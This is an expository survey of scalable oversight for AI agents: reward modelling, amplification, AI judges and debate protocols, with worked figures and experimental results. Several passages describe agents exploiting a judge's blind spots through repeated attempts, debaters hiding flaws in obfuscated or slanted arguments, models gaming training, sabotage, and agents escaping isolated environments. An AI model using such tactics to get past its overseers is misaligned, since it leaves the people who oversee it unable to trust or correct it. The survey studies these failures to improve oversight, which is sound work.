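Comparisons work only if people can tell which behaviour is better. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assume that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. They note that yes-or-no questions are an exception, because checking the answer can be as hard as finding it. The assumption usually holds again if the user also wants an explanation, which is easier to check than to produce.

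*Recursive reward modelling* is a proposed method for training agents on tasks whose results people can't evaluate alone. People first train an agent on a task they can judge. That agent then helps them evaluate a harder task, and the judgements they make with its help train the reward model for the next agent, which can help with a still harder task.

Suppose an engineer needs 100 hours to check a bridge design, but only one hour with four helpers that check the loads, materials, costs and regulations. If training each helper took 50 hours of human judgements, training all four would take 200 hours, and they would save time overall from the third bridge onwards. The saving depends on reusing the helpers, and the engineer still has to combine their reports. If the load checker has learned to overlook a certain weakness, the engineer may approve designs that have it, and the next agent trained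 on those approvals will learn to produce such designs.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the ideal form of this process as a tree of people consulting models that were trained by people consulting models. It concludes that whether such a tree would do what people intend is "a very open question".

### Splitting questions into easier ones

*Iterated amplification* applies a similar idea to answering questions. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), an expert splits a question into subquestions, gives them to copies of a model and combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. At first its answers are random, so the expert can answer only easy questions. Once the model has learned those, the expert can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which the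 model learns in turn. A second model learns to imitate how the expert splits questions and combines answers, so the expert doesn't have to do this for every training example.

One of the test tasks uses a rule that shuffles the numbers from 1 to 64. To find where the number 5 ends up after 64 shuffles, an expert could ask where it is after 32, and then where the number in that position ends up after another 32. Repeated halving leads to questions about a single shuffle, whose answers anyone can look up.

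On five such tasks, amplification needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. At ten seconds each, 20,000 examples would take a person 56 hours, and 20 million answers would take 56,000 hours. However, a hand-written program took the expert's place, so the experiments don't show whether people can split up real questions, such as those about economic policy. Christiano and colleagues also expect realistic tasks to need many more examples.

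### Labels from another model

Developers can save the most human labelling by having an AI model do the labelling. *What Is AI Safety?* lists reinforcement learning from both human and synthetic preferences as standard ways to train language models.

Scalable oversight is attractive for computer-use agents because they need so much grading. In *RLAnything*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to carry out tasks on a desktop computer. Each round of training included 12 tasks, with eight attempts per task and up to 30 actions per attempt, or as many as 2,880 actions in total. A person who spent ten seconds grading each action would need up to eight hours per round.

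In their system, a language model gives three verdicts on each step, +1 for a good step and −1 for a bad one. The reward for the step is

R = O + average verdict

where O is +1 if the whole attempt succeeded and −1 if it failed. A human-written script determines O. If two of three verdicts are favourable, the step earns 1.33 in a successful attempt and −0.67 in a failed one. The reward model is itself trained to give verdicts with the same sign as R. Another model makes tasks easier or harder so that the agent neither always fails nor always succeeds.

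Wang and colleagues then trained an agent on the improved reward model's verdicts alone. It did better than an agent trained only on the scripts' results, plausibly because it got feedback on every step instead of once per attempt. Using a reward model this way could save people from writing a script for every new task. But the scripts had helped to train the reward model, so the experiment doesn't show that a reward model can become this good without them.

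A judge that is good enough for training can also be too unreliable to prevent catastrophes. The improved reward model agreed with the votes of a stronger model on 91.3 per cent of individual steps. Many of its errors may cancel out over thousands of steps, but an overseer that wrongly allowed 9 per cent of catastrophic actions could not replace a person. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* adds that AI evaluators may have hidden biases, and that more powerful models may learn to exploit them.

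### A perfect grade can still come too late

The main objection to relying on these methods in a dangerous environment is that they score an action only after the agent has taken it. Even a reward model whose scores always matched its users' judgments could penalise a collision only after it had happened.

Grades can help somewhat earlier if people penalise warning signs. People who compare clips of a car will probably prefer the one in which it stays further from the kerb, and the car may learn to keep its distance before it hits anything. This should make accidents rarer, but only those preceded by warning signs that the agent survives and people notice.

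### Low stakes and high stakes

How much the delay matters depends on how much harm one bad decision can do. Paul Christiano's essay *low stakes alignment* defines a setting as low-stakes if people don't care much about any small number of decisions, only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, and k the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results. Over T decisions, the goal is to lose no more than about

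ρ × k × √T

compared with a system that always acts as intended. Suppose an email assistant's worst mistake costs $1 and its developers retrain it after every 100 emails. Ignoring constants, it may lose $100,000 over a million emails, or ten cents each. Over 100 million emails, the figure falls to one cent each. If one mistake could cost $10 million, the system could do a billion dollars of damage before the first retraining, and the bound would be no comfort.

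Christiano argues that a good enough objective is sufficient in a low-stakes setting, because retraining will correct the system whenever circumstances change. The mathematical guarantee covers only models simpler than neural networks, but he expects something similar to hold for neural networks. He treats catastrophes as a separate part of the problem. Even in low-stakes settings, thousands of small changes that nobody understands could add up to a disaster.

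Some settings are low-stakes only because a person is there to prevent harm. Kendall's car could learn from its mistakes on a private road because a driver corrected each one. Grading may be enough for training in such a setting, but someone still has to intervene when the system makes a mistake.

### An argument for an isolated datacentre

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), sets out what developers would have to show before they could rely on scalable oversight. In its scenario, developers train a model through debate, in which two AI systems argue and a judge decides who is right, and then use the model for AI research inside their company. One copy answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The developers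 then reset the datacentre.

The safety case rests on four claims, where ε is an acceptable error rate:

- Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
- At that level of play, the model makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε of cases.
- Continued training during use keeps the error rate below ε.
- Mistakes at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

For the fourth claim, UK AISI assumes that every mistake is as harmful as possible, as if the model were choosing its mistakes to cause damage. A model that takes 10,000 actions before a reset, with an error rate of one in 1,000, will make about ten mistakes. That is very unlikely to be enough for sabotage that requires 50 bad actions, but the model will almost certainly have the chance to commit sabotage that requires only one. To keep the chance of even one mistake below 1 per cent, the error rate would have to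 be about one in a million. By the 3/N rule, showing such a rate would take about three million independent tests without an error.

UK AISI therefore claims that its argument is sufficient only for low-stakes settings. In high-stakes settings, the fourth claim is false by definition, and the third fails because retraining can't undo serious harm. UK AISI also acknowledges that the argument "is not strong with current techniques", even at low stakes. For instance, nobody knows how to guarantee that a model didn't avoid certain strategies during training to keep the training from reinforcing them.

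The datacentre is low-stakes only if it is well isolated. Developers can't take this isolation for granted, because OpenAI's agents escaped from supposedly isolated environments twice in 2026. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases more broadly for paying too little attention to reducing hazards throughout a system's life, which is standard practice in safety-critical industries. UK AISI's sketch partly meets this standard because it includes regular resets and continued training, but it works through only one of its three threats, sabotaged research. It leaves the other two, malicious code and escape from the datacentre, to be covered by similar arguments.

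### Could the judge decide before each action?

One reply, suggested by UK AISI, is to judge *candidate actions*, which the system has proposed but not yet carried out. Developers could then block bad proposals and still train the system on them, but judging every action in advance makes each one slower and more expensive.

The table shows the rough scale, assuming that an AI judge takes two seconds and costs a tenth of a cent per action, and that a person paid $30 an hour spends ten minutes studying each action with AI assistance. All four figures are illustrative, and the times assume that actions are judged one after another.

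| Actions to judge | AI judge | Person with AI assistance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (a session with a software agent) | 7 minutes, $0.20 | 33 hours, $1,000 |
| 20,000 (the human phase in Pong) | 11 hours, $20 | 3,300 hours, $100,000 |
| 100 million (the estimate for Montezuma's Revenge) | 6.3 years, $100,000 | 1,900 years, $500 million |

A software agent can wait two seconds for a judgement, and Claude Code's auto mode already does something similar, but a car at 30 miles per hour travels 27 metres in that time. A ten-minute human judgement is practical only for rare decisions, such as whether to release a finished research paper, and something else has to identify those decisions reliably.

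The agent can also find the judge's errors through repeated attempts. If the judge misses 1 per cent of dangerous actions at random, an agent that tries 100 dangerous variants has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one past the judge. It may then learn to repeat that action, as the Road Runner agent did.

Judging an action several times helps only if the errors are independent. UK AISI would accept a research paper only if it passed several separate debates. If each debate missed a flaw one time in ten, three independent debates would all miss it one time in 1,000. But a flaw that exploits a consistent weakness in the judge could pass all three, and UK AISI recognises that successful sabotage would need this kind of flaw. It expects judging candidate actions to help with the third claim but not to fully resolve the problems with the fourth.

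### Could the agent make its mistakes somewhere safe?

Another response is to allow catastrophes in a staged training phase, for instance with crash-test dummies on a closed track. Grading works well there because nobody is hurt and people can see what an action led to. Christiano's simulated robots could fall over repeatedly without harm.

However, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* predicts that some real-world exploration will always be necessary. The rallies in Pong also suggest that a reward model trained only on the staged phase may fail when the agent's behaviour changes later, so people would have to keep grading after the agent moves to the real road. If a collision there is unacceptable, someone or something must also be ready to intervene from the first minute.

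### Could better judgements train the overseer?

The most promising way to deal with slow oversight is to train a fast overseer on slow, careful judgements. People with AI assistance could spend ten minutes on each difficult example, and the overseer would learn to reach the same verdict in milliseconds. Iterated amplification already works this way, training a model to answer directly the questions that previously required a team of model copies. The delay and most of the cost then occur during training instead of with every action.

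Better labels can make a large difference, as the corrected labels in Road Runner did. An AI judge could also eliminate most of the human time spent on each label. But it wouldn't make catastrophes more common in the data, and in a real environment someone would still have to stop any catastrophes it missed.

Good labels also cannot cover situations that nobody has labelled. Developers can retrain an overseer after each miss, which works well when the stakes are low, but in a high-stakes setting a miss may lead to catastrophe before they can retrain it.

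## How much human judgement does debate need in theory?

A person with ten minutes to study a proposed action can't read an argument that runs to a million steps. In debate, two AI systems argue about the answer until they narrow their disagreement to one small point, and the judge checks only that point. Proofs about idealised debates show that the judge needs to check very little, even for enormous problems. But these proofs don't limit how long each check takes, and the strongest of them assume that the debaters can find the flaw in any false argument.

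### One path through the argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each system is trained to win. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

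Suppose two systems debate where someone should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other answers Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side expects that no further reply of its own would change the judge's mind. The full case for either destination is a huge tree of arguments and replies, but the debate follows only one path through it.

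That path is good evidence only if both systems choose their strongest reply at every turn. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur can get a good idea of which professional is stronger by seeing who wins, without understanding the moves. Their proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and they say only experiments can settle whether this is true in a particular setting. Where it is false, training would reward systems for being persuasive instead of honest.

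### Problems a weak judge can settle

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input, n. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. If the steps double with each extra bit of input, the growth is exponential. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Three classes of problem matter for debate:

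- *P* contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
- *NP* contains those where an algorithm can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time, though finding the proof may take far longer. Solving a large sudoku is an example.
- *PSPACE* contains those that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Working out who wins a Go game with a limited number of turns is an example.

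Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm. Alone, this judge can solve the problems in P. If a single AI system supplies answers with proofs, the judge can solve the problems in NP. With two perfect debaters, it can solve every problem in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is much larger than NP.

Counting the prime numbers up to a billion shows how this works. A *proponent* defends an answer and a *critic* attacks it. The proponent states how many primes there are up to a billion and how many up to half a billion. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the critic says which. The proponent splits that half the same way, and after 30 rounds only one number is left. The judge adds and subtracts a few counts along the way and finally checks whether that number is prime.

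### Twenty-three bits for a million gates

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work more exactly. It defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits of the input and debate transcript that a judge must inspect to decide a yes-or-no question correctly. Only the bits the judge reads are counted, so the debaters can write as much as they like.

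Their main technique is *cross-examination*. It treats a computation as a *circuit*, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one.

1. The proponent writes down the output of every gate.
2. The critic either accepts the result or gives the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads that number, the gate's claimed output and its two inputs, and checks this one gate.

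If the proponent's final answer is wrong, at least one gate must be wrong, so the critic has something to point to. If every gate is right, any gate the critic chooses will pass the check. In a circuit with s gates, a gate's number takes log₂ s bits to write, so

bits inspected ≤ log₂ s + 3

Doubling the size of the computation therefore adds only one bit. The table assumes 0.8 seconds for each bit or gate, the speed of the Pong labelling.

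| Gates | Bits inspected | Time to inspect them | Time to check every gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 23 | 18 seconds | 9 days |
| 1 billion | 33 | 26 seconds | 25 years |
| 1 trillion | 43 | 34 seconds | 25,000 years |

The debaters could instead trace the circuit backwards from its output, one layer at a time. The judge would then read one bit per layer and one bit of the input. For a circuit with a million gates in 1,000 layers, that is 1,001 bits rather than 23.

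### Logarithmic queries

The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues is that a judge who inspects a number of bits proportional to log n can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomial amount of fixed advice for each input size. Debates of polynomial length can settle the same class of problems when the judge is a polynomial-size circuit. A judge therefore needs to inspect only logarithmically many bits to decide any problem that such a debate can settle.

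The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's reasoning. After an ordinary debate, the proponent writes out the computation the judge would have used to reach a verdict, gate by gate. The critic looks for a mistake in it, and the judge checks only the gate the critic names. If the input has n = 1,000,000 bits and the judge's computation has n³ gates, the judge inspects at most 63 bits instead of evaluating all 10¹⁸ gates.

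In the other direction, if a judge reads ℓ bits and chooses each one based on the bits already read, there are fewer than 2^ℓ positions the judge could ever read. If ℓ is a small multiple of log₂ n, this number is polynomial in n. The debaters can then skip every round the judge would never read, which makes the debate short enough for PSPACE/poly.

The same counting gives a lower bound on ℓ. If the answer can depend on any of the n input bits, the judge must have some chance of reading each one, so ℓ must be at least log₂ n, or about 20 bits for a million-bit input. Letting the judge choose bits at random and be wrong a third of the time can lower this bound by at most about three bits.

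The theorem allows the number of queries to be any fixed multiple of log n, and the multiple depends on the problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, but 20 is the minimum, and the upper bound in the example with n³ gates is three times as high.

### From bits to working hours

The number of bits a judge inspects is a poor measure of human effort. Of the 23 bits for a million gates, 20 are only an address, which a computer can look up, so the judge only has to check one gate. In a debate about medical research, the disputed step might be whether a clinical trial has a serious flaw, and an expert might need two hours to decide. Debate would still be very valuable if the expert had to do this once instead of a thousand times, but it can't reduce the judge's time below what the disputed step takes.

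The transcript can also be too long for a person to read. For a circuit with a billion gates, the proponent writes a billion bits, and the critic has to search them all before the judge can start.

The theorem also assumes that the judge is right about the step they check, which decides the whole verdict. Repeating the check with other people won't correct a blind spot they all share. If judges always misjudge a kind of step that makes up 0.1 per cent of a million-step argument, the proponent has a thousand places to hide a false step, and training would reward it for finding them, as in Road Runner. Irving and colleagues worry particularly about *belief bias*, the tendency to accept an argument because one already believes its conclusion. They suggest using several judges, training them, or limiting debate to questions people judge well.

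The logarithmic saving applies within a single debate, but an agent that acts in the world needs one debate per action. With a 23-bit debate about each frame, the 2.5 years of labelling for Montezuma's Revenge would become 58 years. Debate saves time only where direct judgement is slow or impossible, so it wouldn't help with events that a person can easily recognise, such as the agent falling off a ledge.

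Irving and colleagues would train a reward model to predict human verdicts, so that people need to give fewer of them. After training, their system would answer without holding a debate, so debate would not block a harmful action at that stage. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, would keep the critic running after training and trust the proponent's output unless the critic objects. The critic would then do the job of a learned overseer, with no human involved, and like one it may fail when situations change. Irving and colleagues did not design debate to prevent such failures, and they expect it to need other methods alongside it.

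### Flaws that neither side can find

The results so far assume debaters with unlimited computing power. With real systems, a proponent can split a false claim into parts so that both sides know one part is false but neither can tell which. Beth Barnes described this problem, called *obfuscated arguments*, in 2020. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that it had emerged on its own in earlier experiments.

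In their example, the proponent claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two 300-digit primes. Any number above 1 that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, so the proponent divides the numbers in that interval into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both sides can quickly show with the Miller–Rabin test that the number is not prime, so one of the ten claims must be false. But to identify which one, they would have to find the factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. The security of RSA encryption depends on this difficulty.

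The critic therefore has to guess a range. After a few more splits, it has almost certainly ended up in a range that contains no factor, so the judge rules for the proponent.

In this case, the judge could run the Miller–Rabin test as well. There may be no such test for a claim about a drug or a large program, and then the judge would see only a critic that objects to an argument but cannot say where it fails. A false argument can win by being complicated if judges side with the proponent in such cases, but if they side with the critic, true arguments lose whenever they are too complicated to defend in full.

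### Writing out every step

The doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoids the problem by making the proponent write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. The critic can go through the steps one by one, so finding a flaw takes about as much computing as producing the argument. The honest side can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, the judge needs a human verdict on only one step, however long the argument is. If an AI system drafted a contract, for example, a person would read only the disputed passage.

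But this works only for arguments short enough to write out. For the 600-digit number, the proponent would have to show a separate check for every possible factor, which is impossible. For a large program, the proponent would have to explain every part in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. The debaters must also predict human judgements very accurately, because they can't ask a person about each step. It is an open question whether the guarantee would hold if people were consistently wrong about some steps.

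A second version allows for disagreement between people. Suppose the proponent reviews research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study because of its methods. It states a 75 per cent chance that a person would call the study flawed. If the critic disputes this, human raters vote, and the proponent wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 75 per cent.

The number of votes doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be enormous. It depends on a constant K, which limits how much the final result can change when human judgements change slightly. If no judgement's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K × δ. Even for K = 1, the published protocol tests the proponent's estimate to within 1 part in 600, which takes

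192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 20 million votes

At ten seconds per vote, settling one disputed step would take about 55,000 hours, so a constant number of human judgements isn't necessarily small. The number of votes comes from constants in a proof, and a practical version would presumably use a much rougher test.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, use this version to show that a correct verdict doesn't determine what else the judge comes to believe from a debate. Several accurate arguments may each be enough to win, so a debater can choose among them for another purpose. In a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, the debater could select true evidence that also suggests the owner neglected maintenance. Holland and colleagues propose letting the critic challenge a persistent slant across many steps, as well as a single error. This makes the slant they study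 much harder to sustain, but the judge then has to check a series of steps instead of one.

### Probabilities instead of a search

*Prover-estimator debate*, first published in 2025, is meant for arguments that are too long to write out. The proponent splits a claim into a few subclaims, and the critic estimates how likely each one is to be true. The proponent then picks a subclaim and states whether the critic's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this process on the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. The proponent earns a reward only if it was right about the direction of the critic's error, and the reward increases with the size of the error.

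The critic can now reject the original claim without finding the flaw. If it has no idea which of the ten ranges contains the factor, it can give each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true, while stating that exactly one is false. A proponent that can't find the factor either will probably pick a range without one. The critic's estimate for that range is then off by only 10 percentage points, and by about one after another split into ten, so the proponent gains very little.

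Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the critic can do this with computing power comparable to the proponent's, provided that each claim is split into only a few subclaims. The bound on the critic's work includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

However, the critic can also defeat a true argument by giving low probabilities to many of its subclaims. An honest proponent is therefore sure to win only with a *stable* argument. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. Suppose a proponent claims that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion depends on all 100 steps being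 right, ρ is 100. When a true claim has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects it. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but it makes debate less useful.

The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound. It concerns the average over many questions and assumes the critic can adapt to whatever strategy the proponent has settled on. The guaranteed average reward for an honest proponent is only 1/ρ^(d+1) when the argument is d levels deep. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, that is about one four-millionth of the largest possible reward in the last round. This is the worst case, but a system would find it very hard to learn honesty from such a small advantage. Three new co-authors also found an error in the original proof's definition of stability and corrected it for the July 2026 version. The claim in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that well-trained debaters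 rarely make mistakes would need support from guarantees of this kind.

### Arguments that depend on every step

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. In its protocol, the proponent splits a claim into subclaims and states which are true. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in these answers, and wins immediately if the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The debate ends with a simple claim, which a person checks.

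In the drug example, if the claim is false, checking a random one of the studies counted as supporting it gives at least a one in four chance of finding a false subclaim. If the proponent counts only 50 supporting studies out of 99, a single mistake would overturn the majority, and the critic can reject the argument as too sensitive.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, so about 190 debates will expose it with 95 per cent probability. Each debate needs one human check. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking all the claims at the lowest level would take 970,299 checks. With ten levels, however, the protocol needs about three million debates. Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol makes honesty the best strategy whatever the other side does, and its guarantee applies to each individual question.

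Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can succeed with far fewer than ρᵈ queries if it can only ask for human judgements and knows nothing about how people reach them. But this limit counts the judge's queries together with the critic's, which are predictions of what a person would say, so it applies to the total work of checking rather than the number of questions people must answer. A critic that predicted these judgements well could do most of the search, though people would then have to trust its predictions.

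The sensitivity limit is a serious obstacle to using debate to prevent catastrophes, because a single harmful step makes a plan unsafe. If the critic can recognise the harmful step, doubly-efficient debate needs only one human check. If it can't, and a plan of 1,000 steps contains one harmful step, a random check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. A 95 per cent chance of finding it would take nearly 3,000 debates with one human check each, nearly three times as many checks as going through every step.

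A proponent could do better with an argument that still holds if part of it is wrong, such as the claim that at least one of three independent safeguards would prevent the harm. If that claim is false, all three safeguards would fail, so checking any one of them would reveal a failure.

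## Do debate and AI-assisted judging work in experiments?

Since 2022, researchers have tested whether people and models judge more accurately when AI systems debate or criticise each other's work. Accuracy often improves when the debaters have information the judge lacks, but improves less reliably when they are only more capable than the judge. There is much less evidence on how much human time these methods take, and none of these experiments used debate to supervise an agent acting in a real environment.

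### How researchers score a judge

A judge typically has to choose between two answers to a question that is too hard for them, or that concerns a text they can't see. The researchers know the correct answer, so they can score every verdict. They usually compare some of these conditions:

- In *debate*, two people or AI systems argue for opposite answers.
- In *consultancy*, a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge can often ask questions.
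- In *direct judgement*, the judge decides without help.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy resembles deciding whether to believe a chatbot in everyday life. But consultancy can be too easy a baseline for debate to beat. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) objects that consultancy may force an adviser to defend an answer it would never have chosen. To be worth the judge's time, debate should also lead to better verdicts than direct judgement.

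### Early results and hidden texts

In experiments by Parrish and colleagues (2022), debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve human judges' accuracy on QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported more success with debaters who could read a text hidden from the judge. Skilled human debaters helped judges more than a consultant did, but GPT-4 debaters did not. Many of the errors in consultancy occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

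Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text and found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the verdicts further. Stronger consultants made the verdicts worse because judges agreed with them more often, according to a summary of this research in *Confirmation bias* (2025). But the comparison was not entirely fair. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on these experiments, mentions an AI judge that believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time. If the consultant is wrong half the time, that judge can be right at most 60 per cent of the time.

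In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), weaker language models judged stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. The judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but debate did not consistently beat direct judgement when the debaters had no more information than the judges.

Hidden information explains much of the difference between these results. A debater who can read a text hidden from the judge can quote the decisive passage, so part of the benefit comes from finding evidence and not from checking arguments. When judges can read the text themselves, the advantage of debate shrinks. This affects how far the results apply to agents. The person overseeing Road Runner saw the same screen as the agent and would have gained little from quotations. Someone supervising a software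 agent may face thousands of lines of output with no time to read them, and a debater could point to the line that matters.

Training the debaters also helps. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a language model by having it debate itself. Its win rate against other versions rose from 31 to 67 per cent, and an AI judge's accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points. Consultants trained in a similar way won the judge's vote more often (50 per cent of the time, up from 36) without making the judge more accurate.

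### People who judge debates between AI systems

The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiments had no strong opinions beforehand. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied people who had prior beliefs, about half of which were wrong. The 507 participants were split across five conditions and judged claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic airliners. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words for each. Participants chose a claim before and after reading the debate. Others questioned a single consultant instead.

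| Condition | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, with a different question on the same topic afterwards | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, majority vote of a group | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from a single debate and from both kinds of vote were statistically significant, but the gain on a different question was not.

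The 16-point gain from debate is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the group began below 50 per cent and would probably have reached about 50 per cent if everyone had ignored the debate and tossed a coin. With roughly 100 judges per condition, the margin of error is about ten points, so the final accuracy of 57.6 per cent is not clearly better than chance. The evidence is firmer when Carro and colleagues add the judges who read a debate before discussing it with others. Accuracy in this larger sample was 61.3 per cent.

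The experiment mainly measured accuracy, not time, but the length of the debates gives a rough estimate of reading time. A transcript has at most 600 words, which take about two and a half minutes to read. A gain of 16 percentage points means one extra correct verdict for every six debates, or about 15 minutes of reading. Compared with a coin toss, the gain is only 7.6 points, so each extra correct verdict takes 13 debates and over half an hour of reading.

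Groups that discussed the question for 3 to 10 minutes after the debate were no more accurate than before the discussion, so it is better to have people vote independently. Judges who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, but they gave only 27.6 per cent of the verdicts. Someone who kept only those verdicts would need between three and four debates for each one.

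Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model would save far more time, but the results were mixed. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though the drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

### Minutes per correct answer

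AI assistance can help people without a debate. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did better than the assistant alone or people without it.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, measured how long people took as well as how often they were right. Their method is based on the idea that judging a critique is easier than writing one. A critic compares two answers to a question, explains what is wrong with them and gives an answer of their own. At the next level, someone compares two such critiques, and so on. The participants were 32 graduates, most of whom had worked full-time in data annotation. Each task had 64 multiple-choice questions.

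At first, people did the work at every level of critique. On an English reading test, those who answered the questions themselves took 18.4 minutes per question and were right 49 per cent of the time. Those at the third level took 14.2 minutes and were right 67 per cent of the time. Time per correct answer was therefore 37 minutes for those answering directly and 21 minutes for those at the third level.

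However, the 21 minutes don't include the other participants' work. Each verdict at the third level relied on two answers, two critiques and two critiques of those critiques. Together with the verdict, these took about 117 minutes, or nearly three hours per correct answer. A vote among seven people who answered independently takes about as much human time in total and was right only 57 per cent of the time, so the critiques did improve accuracy. But the method saves human time only if a machine writes the answers and critiques.

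Wen and colleagues next tried this with two Qwen2.5 models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 72 billion. The table shows the average time per question divided by the share of correct answers.

| Human minutes per correct answer | No AI help | Judging AI answers | Judging AI critiques | Judging AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, smaller model | 53 | 43 | 43 | 30 |
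| Maths, larger model | 53 | 37 | 30 | 35 |
| English, smaller model | 65 | 30 | 27 | 26 |
| English, larger model | 65 | 25 | 24 | 23 |

This is good evidence that AI assistance can reduce the human time per correct judgement, by more than half on the English questions. Most of that saving came from having AI answers to compare. Further levels of critique saved less time, and did so less consistently. With 64 questions, changing one or two answers can reverse the order of neighbouring columns.

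The comparison is less favourable if the alternative is to trust the AI, which takes no human time. The larger model's own answers to the English questions were right 65.6 per cent of the time. People who compared those answers were right 67.2 per cent of the time, one more correct answer in 64 questions. At 16.6 minutes per question, that extra answer took nearly 18 hours of human work. In the best cases, where people beat the AI's previous attempt by seven to nine percentage points, each extra correct answer took 4 to 5.5 hours.

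The choice of questions also affected these figures. Wen and colleagues left out any question that a model always or never answered correctly. In ordinary use, people would also review answers to questions that the model always gets right, where they can only confirm the answer or introduce a mistake.

The models were poor at replacing people as critics. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model compared two answers, its own answer was correct 98.4 per cent of the time if both were correct and 1.1 per cent of the time if both were wrong, so it added little in either case. When one was right and the other wrong, it did only slightly better than chance. These models are small by current standards, and newer ones may be better critics.

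### When one critic is enough

AI-written critiques also help people find flaws in summaries and computer code, as Elasky and colleagues note in their review of earlier research. But AI critics sometimes report flaws that don't exist, and reviewers have to spend time checking those too.

Elasky and colleagues tested debate with AI judges on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge could see the whole problem and the solution, so the critic could not help simply by revealing hidden information. The main measure was accuracy, with equal weight given to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Debate with the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other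 two.

In the successful pairs, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected about as many correct ones as before.

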